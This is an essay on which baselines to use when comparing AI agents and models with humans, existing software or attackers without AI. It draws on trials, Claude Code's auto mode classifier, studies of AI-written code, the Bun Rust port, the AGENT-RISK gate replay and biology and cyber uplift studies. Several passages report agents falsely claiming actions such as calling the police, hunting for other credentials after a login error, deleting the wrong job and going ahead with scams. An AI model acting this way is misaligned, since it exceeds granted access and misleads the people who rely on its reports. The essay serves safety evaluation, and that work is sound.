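Mistakes are easier to compare than scams, because a firm can give its staff and an agent the same work and grade both. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The agent classified all 93 emails correctly. But only 11 were malicious, and an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails would still have about a 9 per cent chance of catching all 11.

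The trial also excluded 13 responses that scored below 40 per cent, which was worse than guessing. Excluding them makes sense if those people weren't trying. But it raises the human benchmark, and a firm's real staff include people who aren't trying.

Agents also make errors that a count of wrong answers can miss. He and colleagues recorded agents claiming to have done things they had not done, such as calling the police. GPT-6 made 54 such claims in the Chinese-language tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 made 195. A manager can usually take an employee's word for a phone call, but somebody would have to check these agents' logs, and the comparison should include that extra work.

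### Approving the agent's actions

Many users guard against mistakes and overreach by approving an agent's actions one at a time. The human baseline is then a person who checks the work instead of doing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Its newer "auto mode" passes riskier actions to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. Whether auto mode makes users safer depends on what they would do without it, and Anthropic has argued from more than one baseline.

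Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, claimed only that the feature was less risky than a setting that skips all permission requests. In a test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, auto mode's classifier let through nine, or 17 per cent. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote that whether 17 per cent was acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It called auto mode a substantial improvement on having no check, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

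By August 2026, Anthropic was also using a typical user as the baseline. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A study of 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

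| What the user would do otherwise | Dangerous commands stopped | Auto mode, at 89%, is |
|---|---|---|
| Skip all checks | 0% | 89 points better |
| Approve like the paid testers | 13.6% | about 75 points better |
| Read every request attentively | Not measured | Worse if the user stops more than 89% |

The testers may not represent real users well. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a bad command put nothing of theirs at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Their performance dropped from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which fits Anthropic's explanation that people get used to clicking "approve". But 17 per cent is already very low for people who had only just started, so habit can't be the main reason for that figure. The main reason may be low stakes or unclear requests.

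Anthropic also has data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. These data avoid the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People can be better supervisors than the testers were. Tang and colleagues had participants watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent and stop any task they disliked. Averaged over the 16 designs, participants avoided 72 per cent of the manipulations when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14 designs, but their published rates show 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. Participants often stopped as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which is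 safe but leaves the task undone. They also watched only eight short tasks, whereas a developer may face hundreds of requests a day.

A default setting affects both careless and attentive users, so the baseline for Anthropic's decision is a mixture of the two. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If the rest resemble the testers, users as a whole stop about 10 per cent of dangerous commands. Even if some users are attentive and stop 95 per cent, auto mode would prevent more dangerous commands overall unless those users made up more than about 93 per cent of the total. Anthropic's case is therefore strong as a prediction about the average, even if real users do much better than the testers did. Attentive users would still lose some protection unless they changed the setting back, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes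 changes to production systems themselves.

### Inherited access or a new kind of insider

Writers on company security disagree over whether agents add a new risk. Some say agents only expose access problems a company already has, as Cosgrove (2026) does in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, from a consultancy that sells AI services, explains that an agent added to an existing application can reach whatever the application's accounts and keys can reach. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, disagrees, arguing that agents resemble insiders because they hold valid credentials and improvise.

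Both descriptions can be accurate, because access limits how much damage is possible and behaviour determines how likely it is. The disagreement is partly about whether the baseline is a program or a person. The account used by the invoice firm's old script may have permission to pay anyone, but the script only ever matches invoices to purchase orders. An agent that replaces the script can use those permissions in many more ways, so the risk goes up although the access hasn't changed. If the agent replaces a clerk who used that account, the claim that it merely inherits a risk is more plausible, since the clerk could have misused the account too.

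Agents sometimes exceed their permissions. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching the system for other credentials. Another, told to cancel a user's job on a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Employees also borrow passwords and guess what their managers meant. To show whether agents are worse than employees, someone would have to count unauthorised actions per thousand tasks for both, with the same access and equally vague instructions. Anthropic's examples don't include these rates.

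Vague instructions are a large part of the problem. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 354 agents voiced a concern but went through with the scam anyway, and 317 of them cited the user's request as a reason. Some took a spending limit as consent to an unexpected fee. Agents that stopped often reasoned that the same request did not cover the website's terms. A new employee also has to learn what a manager's request covers, but normally learns this once, from colleagues and corrections, while an agent may need the limits in writing.

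### What restrains employees and what restrains agents

Even if an agent and an employee had the same error rate in a test, they would work under different restraints afterwards.

| Restraint | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Threatens income and career | The firm can switch it off, but it has no salary to lose |
| Legal liability | Victims can sue, and the state can prosecute | Falls on companies or users, if on anyone |
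| Reputation | A bad reference follows the person | Attaches to the developer or the product |
| Check before every action | Usually too slow and intrusive | Software can block individual commands |
| Record of the work | Partial | Can include every command |
| Testing beforehand | Interviews and a trial period | Thousands of simulated cases |

Employees are restrained mostly by what they stand to lose, and experiments with gift cards and fictional details leave most of that out. If fear of dismissal makes people more careful at work, these experiments overstate how often employees fail and make agents look better by comparison. Liability is the least settled issue. Tang and colleagues warn that users, developers and the companies deploying agents can each avoid responsibility for an unsafe action because nobody has assigned it in advance.

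Agents have restraints only if somebody installs them. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic forbids some actions outright, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, and the agent goes back to asking the user for permission after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. An agent with these limits might be an acceptable replacement for an employee even if the same model without them would not be. A comparison with employees should therefore test the agent with the controls it will have at work, and the test should be repeated if the firm loosens them.

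Deliberate harm is the hardest part of the argument to test. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, although it evaluates every model for this before release. Blocking a dangerous action helps regardless of its cause, so a firm can count harmful actions without working out the motive. But an error rate is a poor guide to deliberate harm, because someone who means to do damage can wait until nobody is checking. This problem applies to human workers too. The invoice firm knows roughly how often its clerks make mistakes, but if it has never caught one stealing, it can't tell whether any of them have.

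## Existing software as the baseline

The invoice firm can't tell whether its clerks steal, and it has probably never inspected the software on its computers either. People run operating systems, browser extensions and accounting programs without knowing how many faults they contain. Programmers build new products from free packages whose code they haven't read. Some people conclude that AI-written code, or an AI agent with access to a computer, need only be as safe as this unaudited software.

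### Trusting code without reading it

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison compares coding agents with another team in a large company. If that team gives him a service for resizing images, he reads its documentation, starts using it and treats it as "a semi-black box" until something goes wrong. In a later post, Willison (2026) adds that "eyeballing every line of code" was never the most effective way to check a change. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, euleriancon, similarly wrote in 2025 that "there truly is code that you trust without seeing it". The commenter conceded that AI code was not yet as trustworthy as a well-tested package, but expected that to change.

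The argument extends to agents because ordinary software already has a great deal of access. The blog Arrange Act Assert points out that installing one package can run code from hundreds of others, with access to everything the user's own commands can reach. The blog concludes that people should worry more about installations now that agents run them unwatched, though the same comparison could make an agent with that access seem to add little risk.

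Another Hacker News commenter replied to euleriancon that a package with hundreds of thousands of users is "battle tested". A bug that appears once in 10,000 uses will appear about ten times on the first day if people use the package 100,000 times a day. In a private program that runs ten times a day, the same bug would take nearly three years, on average, to appear. Users of a popular package can also share the work of auditing it, since one person's fix reaches everybody. If an AI writes a separate image resizer for every firm, each resizer needs its own audit. Use is a weaker test of security, because a hole that only an attacker would look for can go unnoticed through millions of ordinary uses.

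The comparison is also weak for agents because most programs, like the invoice firm's old script, use their access in a few fixed ways, and an agent doesn't. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, notes that desktop operating systems put few barriers between one program and another. Every program on the laptop already runs under these weak barriers, but that doesn't show that an agent can safely do the same. Alpert would rather run agents on separate cloud machines, and give company agents their own credentials with fewer permissions.

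### Why the existing standard is hard to measure

Nobody knows how many flaws existing software contains. Aitel and Geer (2025) say in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that the biggest unknown in the field is whether bugs are sparse or dense. Fixing one bug is a real improvement if there are only six, but changes almost nothing if there are 6,000.

Lists of known vulnerabilities can't settle this, because they also depend on how hard anyone has looked:

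known flaws = actual flaws × share of them that inspectors find

Suppose an old program and an AI-written one each contain 100 flaws, and inspectors examine the AI-written one twice as thoroughly.

| | Old program | AI-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Actual flaws | 100 | 100 |
| Share that inspectors find | 20% | 40% |
| Known flaws | 20 | 40 |
| Flaws left after fixing the known ones | 80 | 60 |

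The AI-written program appears to be twice as bad. Once programmers have fixed the known flaws, it is the safer of the two.

This bias could easily arise. *81% of people more wary of dependencies due to AI* describes an informal poll on three social networks in which most respondents said AI had made them warier of packages that other people publish. If they inspect suspected AI code more closely as a result, they will find more flaws in it. The bias can also favour new code, which nobody has had time to examine.

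One way to estimate the share of flaws found is to have two teams inspect the same code independently. If each team finds 20 flaws and 4 of them are the same, each has apparently found about a fifth of the total, which suggests 20 × 20 / 4 = 100 flaws. The estimated total will be too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

A raw count also leaves out exposure. In *How to filter out vibe-coded dependencies*, a thread on a Haskell programming forum, one participant argues that people see a lot of bad AI code only because there is so much AI code. That would be a good reply to someone who had only collected examples, but it doesn't answer a study that measures a rate.

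### Comparisons of human and AI code

Researchers can avoid unequal inspection by running the same automatic scanner over both bodies of code, or by giving programmers the same tasks. AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, summarises a much-cited Stanford University experiment, published in 2023, in which programmers did security-sensitive tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those assistants are long out of date, so the result is mostly of historical interest, although people may still be overconfident about code they didn't write.

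More recent comparisons cover far more code. They disagree, partly because they count flaws in different units.

Patel (2025), in *The 2.74× Problem*, reports a study by the code-review company CodeRabbit of 470 pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer submits to a project). Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, had three AI models write their own versions of 787,562 human-written functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from each function's description. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched public projects for code with comments crediting an AI tool. They matched it with code from the same project written before the project's first known use of AI.

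| What the study counted | Unit | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit: issues of all kinds | Pull request | 10.83 | 6.45 |
| Improta and colleagues: Python with a security warning | Function | 5.7–8.0% | 5.6% |
| Improta and colleagues: Java with a security warning | Function | 6.1–19.6% | 3.0% |
| Improta and colleagues: C with a security warning | Function | 6.7–9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mao and colleagues: all alerts | 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
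| Mao and colleagues: high-risk alerts | 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |

CodeRabbit's figures would mean little if the AI-assisted pull requests were longer than the human ones. If they were 68 per cent longer, both would have the same number of issues per line. CodeRabbit also sells products for dealing with flawed code, as does Patel's company, Pixee.

The unit matters just as much in the comparison of functions. The AI-written functions were roughly half as long as the human ones. In C, the model DeepSeek-Coder had 14 per cent fewer security findings per function than people did, but if its functions were also half as long, it had about 70 per cent more findings per line. About 13 per cent of its C functions were also empty or malformed, so the scanner could not find flaws in them.

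A shorter function may be just as good, or it may leave out the error handling that makes human code long. The scanners don't run the code, so they can't show whether the AI version works. Their warnings also vary in importance. Nearly half of the 429,247 defects that one scanner reported in human Python came from a single rule against using parts of a program that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose.

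The two large studies disagree about Python, Java and C. Improta and colleagues found that AI did worse than people in Python and Java, but had fewer of the most severe findings in C. Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts for AI in Python and Java, and more in C. Counting findings per line of code might explain the disagreement about C, but it would widen the one about Python and Java, where the AI functions in Improta and colleagues' study already had more findings despite being shorter.

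A more likely explanation for Python and Java is that the studies examined different kinds of code. Improta and colleagues tested unedited model output, some of it from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Mao and colleagues looked at code that developers had chosen, edited and added to their projects. This is closer to what people run, though developers who credit an AI in a comment may be unusually careful. Mao and colleagues also found that AI-involved code needed more changes over the following 90 days, so it may need more upkeep even if it starts with a similar number of alerts.

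Newer models haven't removed the problem. Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third of them. They chose tasks prone to problems, so this rate isn't comparable with the human rates in the table. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models passed only about half of its security tasks, but that doesn't show whether programmers would do better. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks whether problems introduced by AI-authored changes in over 6,000 projects survive. Without a matching survival rate for human changes, the AI rate isn't evidence for or against AI.

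The unaudited-software argument depends on comparing finished products, which none of these studies does. Users care how often a program crashes or leaks data, and a very long program can have many flaws even if it has few per line.

### The Bun port

A rewrite of an existing program comes closer, because the old and new versions are supposed to do the same job. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. It was written mostly in Zig (535,496 lines), a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and it suffered from memory leaks and crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, describes using Claude to port it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once and separate copies reviewing every change. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes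 Claude.

His account contains three possible baselines:

- The old code. Version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig version. The port also introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), all since fixed.
- A human rewrite. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody did this, so there is no defect count to compare with.
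- No rewrite. Sumner says the team would never have spent that year, and that "the realistic alternative was to do nothing" and keep fixing bugs.

The old code as it stood is easy to confuse with the code the team would have had without the rewrite. The team would have kept fixing bugs, and it had planned stricter rules for handling memory in Zig. The no-rewrite baseline is therefore an improved version of the old code, with some of the 128 bugs gone.

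It is also unsafe to subtract 19 from 128 and call the port 109 bugs better, because the 128 had accumulated over years of use, whereas the 19 came to light within about eight weeks of the merge. The team also changed how it inspected the code. After the port, it ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing every parser (the parts that read code and data files) with automatically generated input around the clock. This has led to around 15 proposed fixes. Some of these bugs may have been in the Zig version all along.

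Bun's tests are better evidence because the same suite of more than a million checks applied to both versions. The Rust version passed the whole suite on six platforms before the merge, but the 19 regressions still got through, so passing doesn't show that few bugs remain. Sumner also measured one leak directly. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB, which is a clear improvement in the finished product, though only in one respect.

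Even deciding what counts as a regression takes judgement. In one case, the port lowered a limit on file names, which exposed an old mistake in the Zig code. The Rust version crashed, whereas the old version would have written to the wrong part of memory on macOS and Linux. Silently corrupting memory can be much more dangerous than crashing.

Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June 2026, and Willison found signs of it in his own installation. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed", apart from faster starts on Linux, and gives before-and-after startup times from real use. Crash rates from the same source would have been more useful here.

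Some critics doubt that the old code set a high standard. Kelley recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner's early way of working led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Kelley created Zig, so he has an interest in blaming the programmer rather than the language. But if he is right, beating the old code is weak evidence that the new code is good, though it is still a reason for Bun's existing users to switch.

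### Changing one part of an agent

Before the port to Rust, the team had compiled the Zig code on macOS and Linux without bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside its allotted memory. The Rust version has these checks, so part of the difference between the versions comes from a compiler setting, not from Claude or the language.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, propose a way to estimate the effect of changing one part of an AI agent while everything else stays fixed. The baseline is the agent already in use, as recorded in its logs. In their main example, a second model scores each command for risk, and the proposed change is a gate that blocks commands with high scores. The evaluator replays each logged task until the gate would first have acted differently, which leads to one of three results:

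- The gate never blocks anything, so the logged outcome stands.
- The gate blocks a command and ends the task. Harm before that point counts, and the evaluator assumes that no harm follows.
- The gate blocks a command and lets the agent try again. The log can't show what the agent would have done next.

The estimated harm rate is then

q = q₀ + m × p,

where q₀ is the rate of harm that the log settles, m is the share of tasks whose outcome it leaves open, and p is the rate of harm among those. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the log alone gives a range from q₀ to q₀ + m. To narrow it, the evaluator restores a saved copy of the agent's working environment from just before the block and runs only the rest of the task.

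Zhao and colleagues tested two retry gates on 7,200 logged tasks in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). They defined harm as breaking the sandbox's rules. They would approve a gate only if they were confident that it kept the harm rate at or below 25 per cent without too many failed tasks.

| | Log alone | With reruns | Live test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder gate | 24.4–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
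| Stricter gate | 10.0–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log wasn't enough to settle either case, since the 25 per cent ceiling lies inside both ranges. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests. The harm rate without any gate was about 34 per cent, so the milder gate improved on the existing agent but still failed the fixed ceiling. It would have passed if the rule had only required it to be safer than the current system.

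The replay method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the change in advance. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's instructions, 181 of 400 tasks ended early, more than the replay had predicted. Replacing the underlying model caused a bigger problem, because the new model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks. The evaluator could not use the old log and would have to run the tasks from the beginning. The starting point also affects the measured harm rate. In a test where one agent took over another's work, the rate was 17.8 per cent when the second agent started in a clean workspace, against 11.5 per cent in the real sequence.

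A firm can therefore use its logs to assess a stricter gate, but it can learn little from them about next month's model. Even for a gate, the firm needs to check that stopping is harmless. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave it unusable, and Zhao and colleagues did not test for this kind of harm.

### Whether a low standard is good enough

People put up with unaudited software because they have little choice, and an AI developer isn't entitled to the same tolerance. Like the invoice firm's suppliers, users whose data depends on unchecked code still have a claim to something better, even if the standard has long been low. Aitel and Geer want regulators to apply stricter oversight to AI-generated code in high-impact systems, whatever the condition of the older software around it.

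The counterargument is that holding new software to a higher standard keeps worse software in use. If Bun's team had refused to release the port until someone had read all of it, users would have had the memory leaks for longer.

This reply is strong when the new program replaces a worse one. It fails when AI makes software so cheap that people write programs that would not otherwise have existed. Suppose AI-written programs each have half as many flaws as human-written ones, but firms run three times as many programs. The firms would then have one and a half times as many flaws in total, even though each program has fewer.

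AI also makes the old software easier to improve. Sumner's team used Claude to review the Rust code for security flaws, and could have done the same for the Zig code. A fair no-rewrite baseline would include the repairs from such a review, which sets a higher standard than the software people are running today.

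## What an attacker could do without the model

An AI that finds security flaws for a program's owner can also find them for a thief. The baselines for drivers, clerks and old software don't fit this danger, because they test whether an AI does an existing job more safely, and the danger here is that it helps the thief. Evaluators instead ask how much more harm a malicious person could do with the model than with the tools already available.

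Withholding a chatbot's answer protects almost nobody if the answer is also in a library book. If developers ignored what an attacker could do without the model, they would have to treat every correct answer about chemistry as a danger. But this baseline is hard to establish, because attackers don't report how often they fail and the tools available to them change every year.

### A framework for open models

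Kapoor and colleagues worked out this comparison for open models, which developers can't recall once people have downloaded them. They ask anyone who claims that such a model is dangerous to do six things:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
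4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A check of seven earlier misuse studies against this list found six incomplete. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had made anything more dangerous, though their findings may still be correct.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the list to two threats. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had used other programs for this for years and defenders could use the same tools. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a model adapted to one person's face lets someone with no skill make them. So the baseline has to include how much skill the older tools require, as well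 as what an expert could do with them.

The judgement about software flaws applied to the open models of early 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open model, but an evaluator repeating the exercise today could hardly rely on the 2024 judgement.

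### How an uplift trial works

Most of the later experiments address the fourth item on the list, the evidence that a model adds to the risk. They measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools allowed in the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. A model could make people do worse by giving them confident wrong advice.

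*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory work, and the trial's design shows the choices every such trial involves.

The participants in an uplift trial stand in for the attacker. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, 81 per cent of them undergraduates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says most such studies will likely rely on college students, who are probably motivated and already know how to use AI. It also points out that some threats come from groups, which a trial of people working alone doesn't represent. A trial of beginners also can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

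The researchers then assign people to groups at random, so talent and experience differ between the groups only by chance. In this trial, 77 people could use AI models and 76 could not.

The baseline in a trial is the set of tools the control group can use. Hong and colleagues let their control group use search engines, videos and discussion forums (without posting), but blocked AI models on the laptops and the network. The other group had the same tools plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Testing without the classifiers is the right way to measure a model's capabilities, but it may overstate the risk from the product on sale.

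A trial of how much a model helps attackers has to use tasks that resemble the dangerous work without being dangerous. In one trial, participants spent eight weeks attempting five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. If a substitute task is easier than the real one at the point where attackers usually fail, the trial will not measure the model's help where it matters most.

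Assessors scored each task without knowing which group the participant was in. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

Finally, someone has to decide how much uplift would be alarming. Hong and colleagues tested only whether the groups differed, and a real difference isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its biology threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a beginner but gives no figure for "meaningful". A ratio alone would be a poor threshold because a tiny risk can rise by a large percentage and still be tiny.

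### One model, two amounts of uplift

Suppose three groups of beginners take the same test of dangerous knowledge, scored out of 100. All three can search the internet, and two also have a model.

| Group | Average score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 20 | +40 points (3 times the score) |
| Search and last year's model | 56 | +4 points (1.07 times the score) |
| Search and the new model | 60 | |

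If the developer had set its limit at 10 extra points, the new model would exceed it when compared with internet search (40 points) but not when compared with last year's model (4 points). The first figure measures how much more beginners can do with the new model than they could before they had AI, and the second measures what this release changes for someone who already has last year's model. The dispute between pre-AI and post-AI baselines is about which of these should count.

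Internet-only control groups are also becoming artificial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to tell their control group to use a particular Google tab so that no AI summary would appear above the results. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' control group admitted to using AI occasionally anyway. A real attacker wouldn't follow such rules, so these control groups represent a situation that no longer exists. Comparing against them is acceptable for measuring AI's total contribution, but the comparison can't be used to predict what would happen if one company withheld one model.

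### What the biology trials found

Hong and colleagues' main result was null. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

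The null result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. The trial would have needed around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

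Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The gap among regular attenders in the last row of the table is statistically significant, but testing four independent tasks would produce a result that strong by chance about a tenth of the time.

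Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect using models of the same generation. They gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. They reported that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with AI outscored the experts.

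The design was looser than Hong and colleagues'. The ten participants without a science background each did many tasks, alternating between working with and without AI rather than being assigned at random. The other 47 typically did one task each, with or without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the beginners did relative to the experts. The 4.16 figure may also be a ratio of odds rather than of scores, since Zhang and colleagues put the gain in their most extreme single test at only about fourfold. An improvement from 20 to 51 per cent correct multiplies the odds by 4.16 but the score by only about 2.5.

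Even so, the gap between the two studies is too large for the statistics to explain. The most likely explanation is that answering questions about biology and doing biology are different skills, and that the models of mid-2025 helped much more with answering questions. The models gave Hong and colleagues' participants usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for others. A developer could honestly report large uplift on a written test and none in a laboratory study, for the same model and the same internet-only baseline.

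Neither study provides much information about the models of late 2026. A null result for models more than a year old is no evidence that newer ones are harmless. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models alone often outscored the beginners who were using them, so people who learn to use the models better could get more uplift from the same models.

Developers also run such trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 with beginners and found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants. With five people in each group, one unusually able person can change a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

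### Why cyberattacks are harder to test this way

The comparable studies of hacking are weaker evidence of uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave an AI security agent to one beginner and compared the result with 29 people who had entered the same competition a year earlier. With a single participant, nobody can separate the agent's effect from that person's talent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared AI agents working alone with 41 competitors who used AI. That shows how much the people contributed, but an uplift trial has to compare people who use AI with people who don't.

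A trial built around a human user may also be unsuitable for assessing cyberattacks. If a model can carry out most of an attack by itself, the attacker's skill hardly matters, and the limits are how many attacks people choose to launch and how good the defences are. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which the company says Astra meets, describes what the model can do without human intervention and includes no comparison with an unaided person.

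### Estimating an attack step by step

Two papers from the French non-profit SaferAI in December 2025 try to get from a model's abilities to the harm in the world. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The analysts break each attack into steps and estimate the risk with little or no use of AI. They then estimate it again with AI, and the difference is the marginal risk. For each kind of attack,

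yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. In the invented example below, AI raises the chance of success at only one step, but it also attracts more attackers and lets them try more often.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
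| Groups attacking | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of staying unnoticed | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per success | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Expected harm per year | €1.0 million | €2.7 million |

The marginal risk is €1.7 million a year. Harm has risen 2.7-fold, but an uplift trial of the whole attack would show only a 1.5-fold rise in the chance of success, from 2 to 3 per cent. The trial can't detect the extra attackers and attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

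The analysts based the estimates without AI on intelligence about past attacks, case studies and expert review. For the estimates with AI, they asked how each number would change if a model could solve problems of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking ability. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine kinds of attack, discussed their disagreements and answered again. The analysts also had language models play the part of experts to estimate many more numbers. They used simulation to combine the individual ranges into a range for the total harm.

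In seven of the nine cases, the estimated harm was higher with the AI of the time than without it. The estimates rose significantly further under the assumption that AI could reliably solve every problem in the two tests. The increase came from more attackers and attempts in some cases, and from higher success rates or greater damage in others.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and uplift trials leave out those quantities. The language models tended to estimate a lower added risk than the human experts did, and with more certainty. One expert checked all the language models' values for implausible ones. This check depends on the reviewer's ability to notice a wrong number, which researchers can test by planting falsified estimates among the real ones. If the reviewer approved the falsified estimates as readily as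 the real ones, the approval would be very weak evidence that the values are plausible.

Errors in the four factors also multiply, so if each factor could be half or twice its estimate, the total could be up to 16 times too low or too high. A mistake that affects both columns distorts the ratio less than the difference. If there were really 200 attacking groups without AI and 240 with it, the harm would still rise 2.7-fold, but the marginal risk would double to €3.4 million.

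Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They publish the figures so that critics can say which number is wrong, an advantage over calling the risk "moderate". Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a model predicting ten times more damage can be checked against later losses. This works better for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, than for biological weapons, where attacks are so rare that their absence gives little more than an upper limit on the risk. As criminals use AI more, though, recent cybercrime records will no longer show crime without AI.

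### Baselines written into rules

Some company policies and at least one law now include a version of this baseline, and small differences in wording determine what each allows.

OpenAI applies its framework's "net new" test when choosing which kinds of danger to track. The harm must be one that people could not cause without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those available in 2021. A harm also counts as new if it was possible before but not at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. The test is fairly broad, since a model that only makes a known attack much cheaper can meet it. But it misses attacks that become more common, perhaps because AI gives more people the idea, without any change in scale, cost or kind of attacker.

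The year is only an example, and it is hard to reconcile with the word "currently" in the same sentence. Suppose somebody first put dangerous instructions on an ordinary website in 2024. A model that repeats them offers something new compared with the tools that existed in 2021, but not compared with the tools that exist today.

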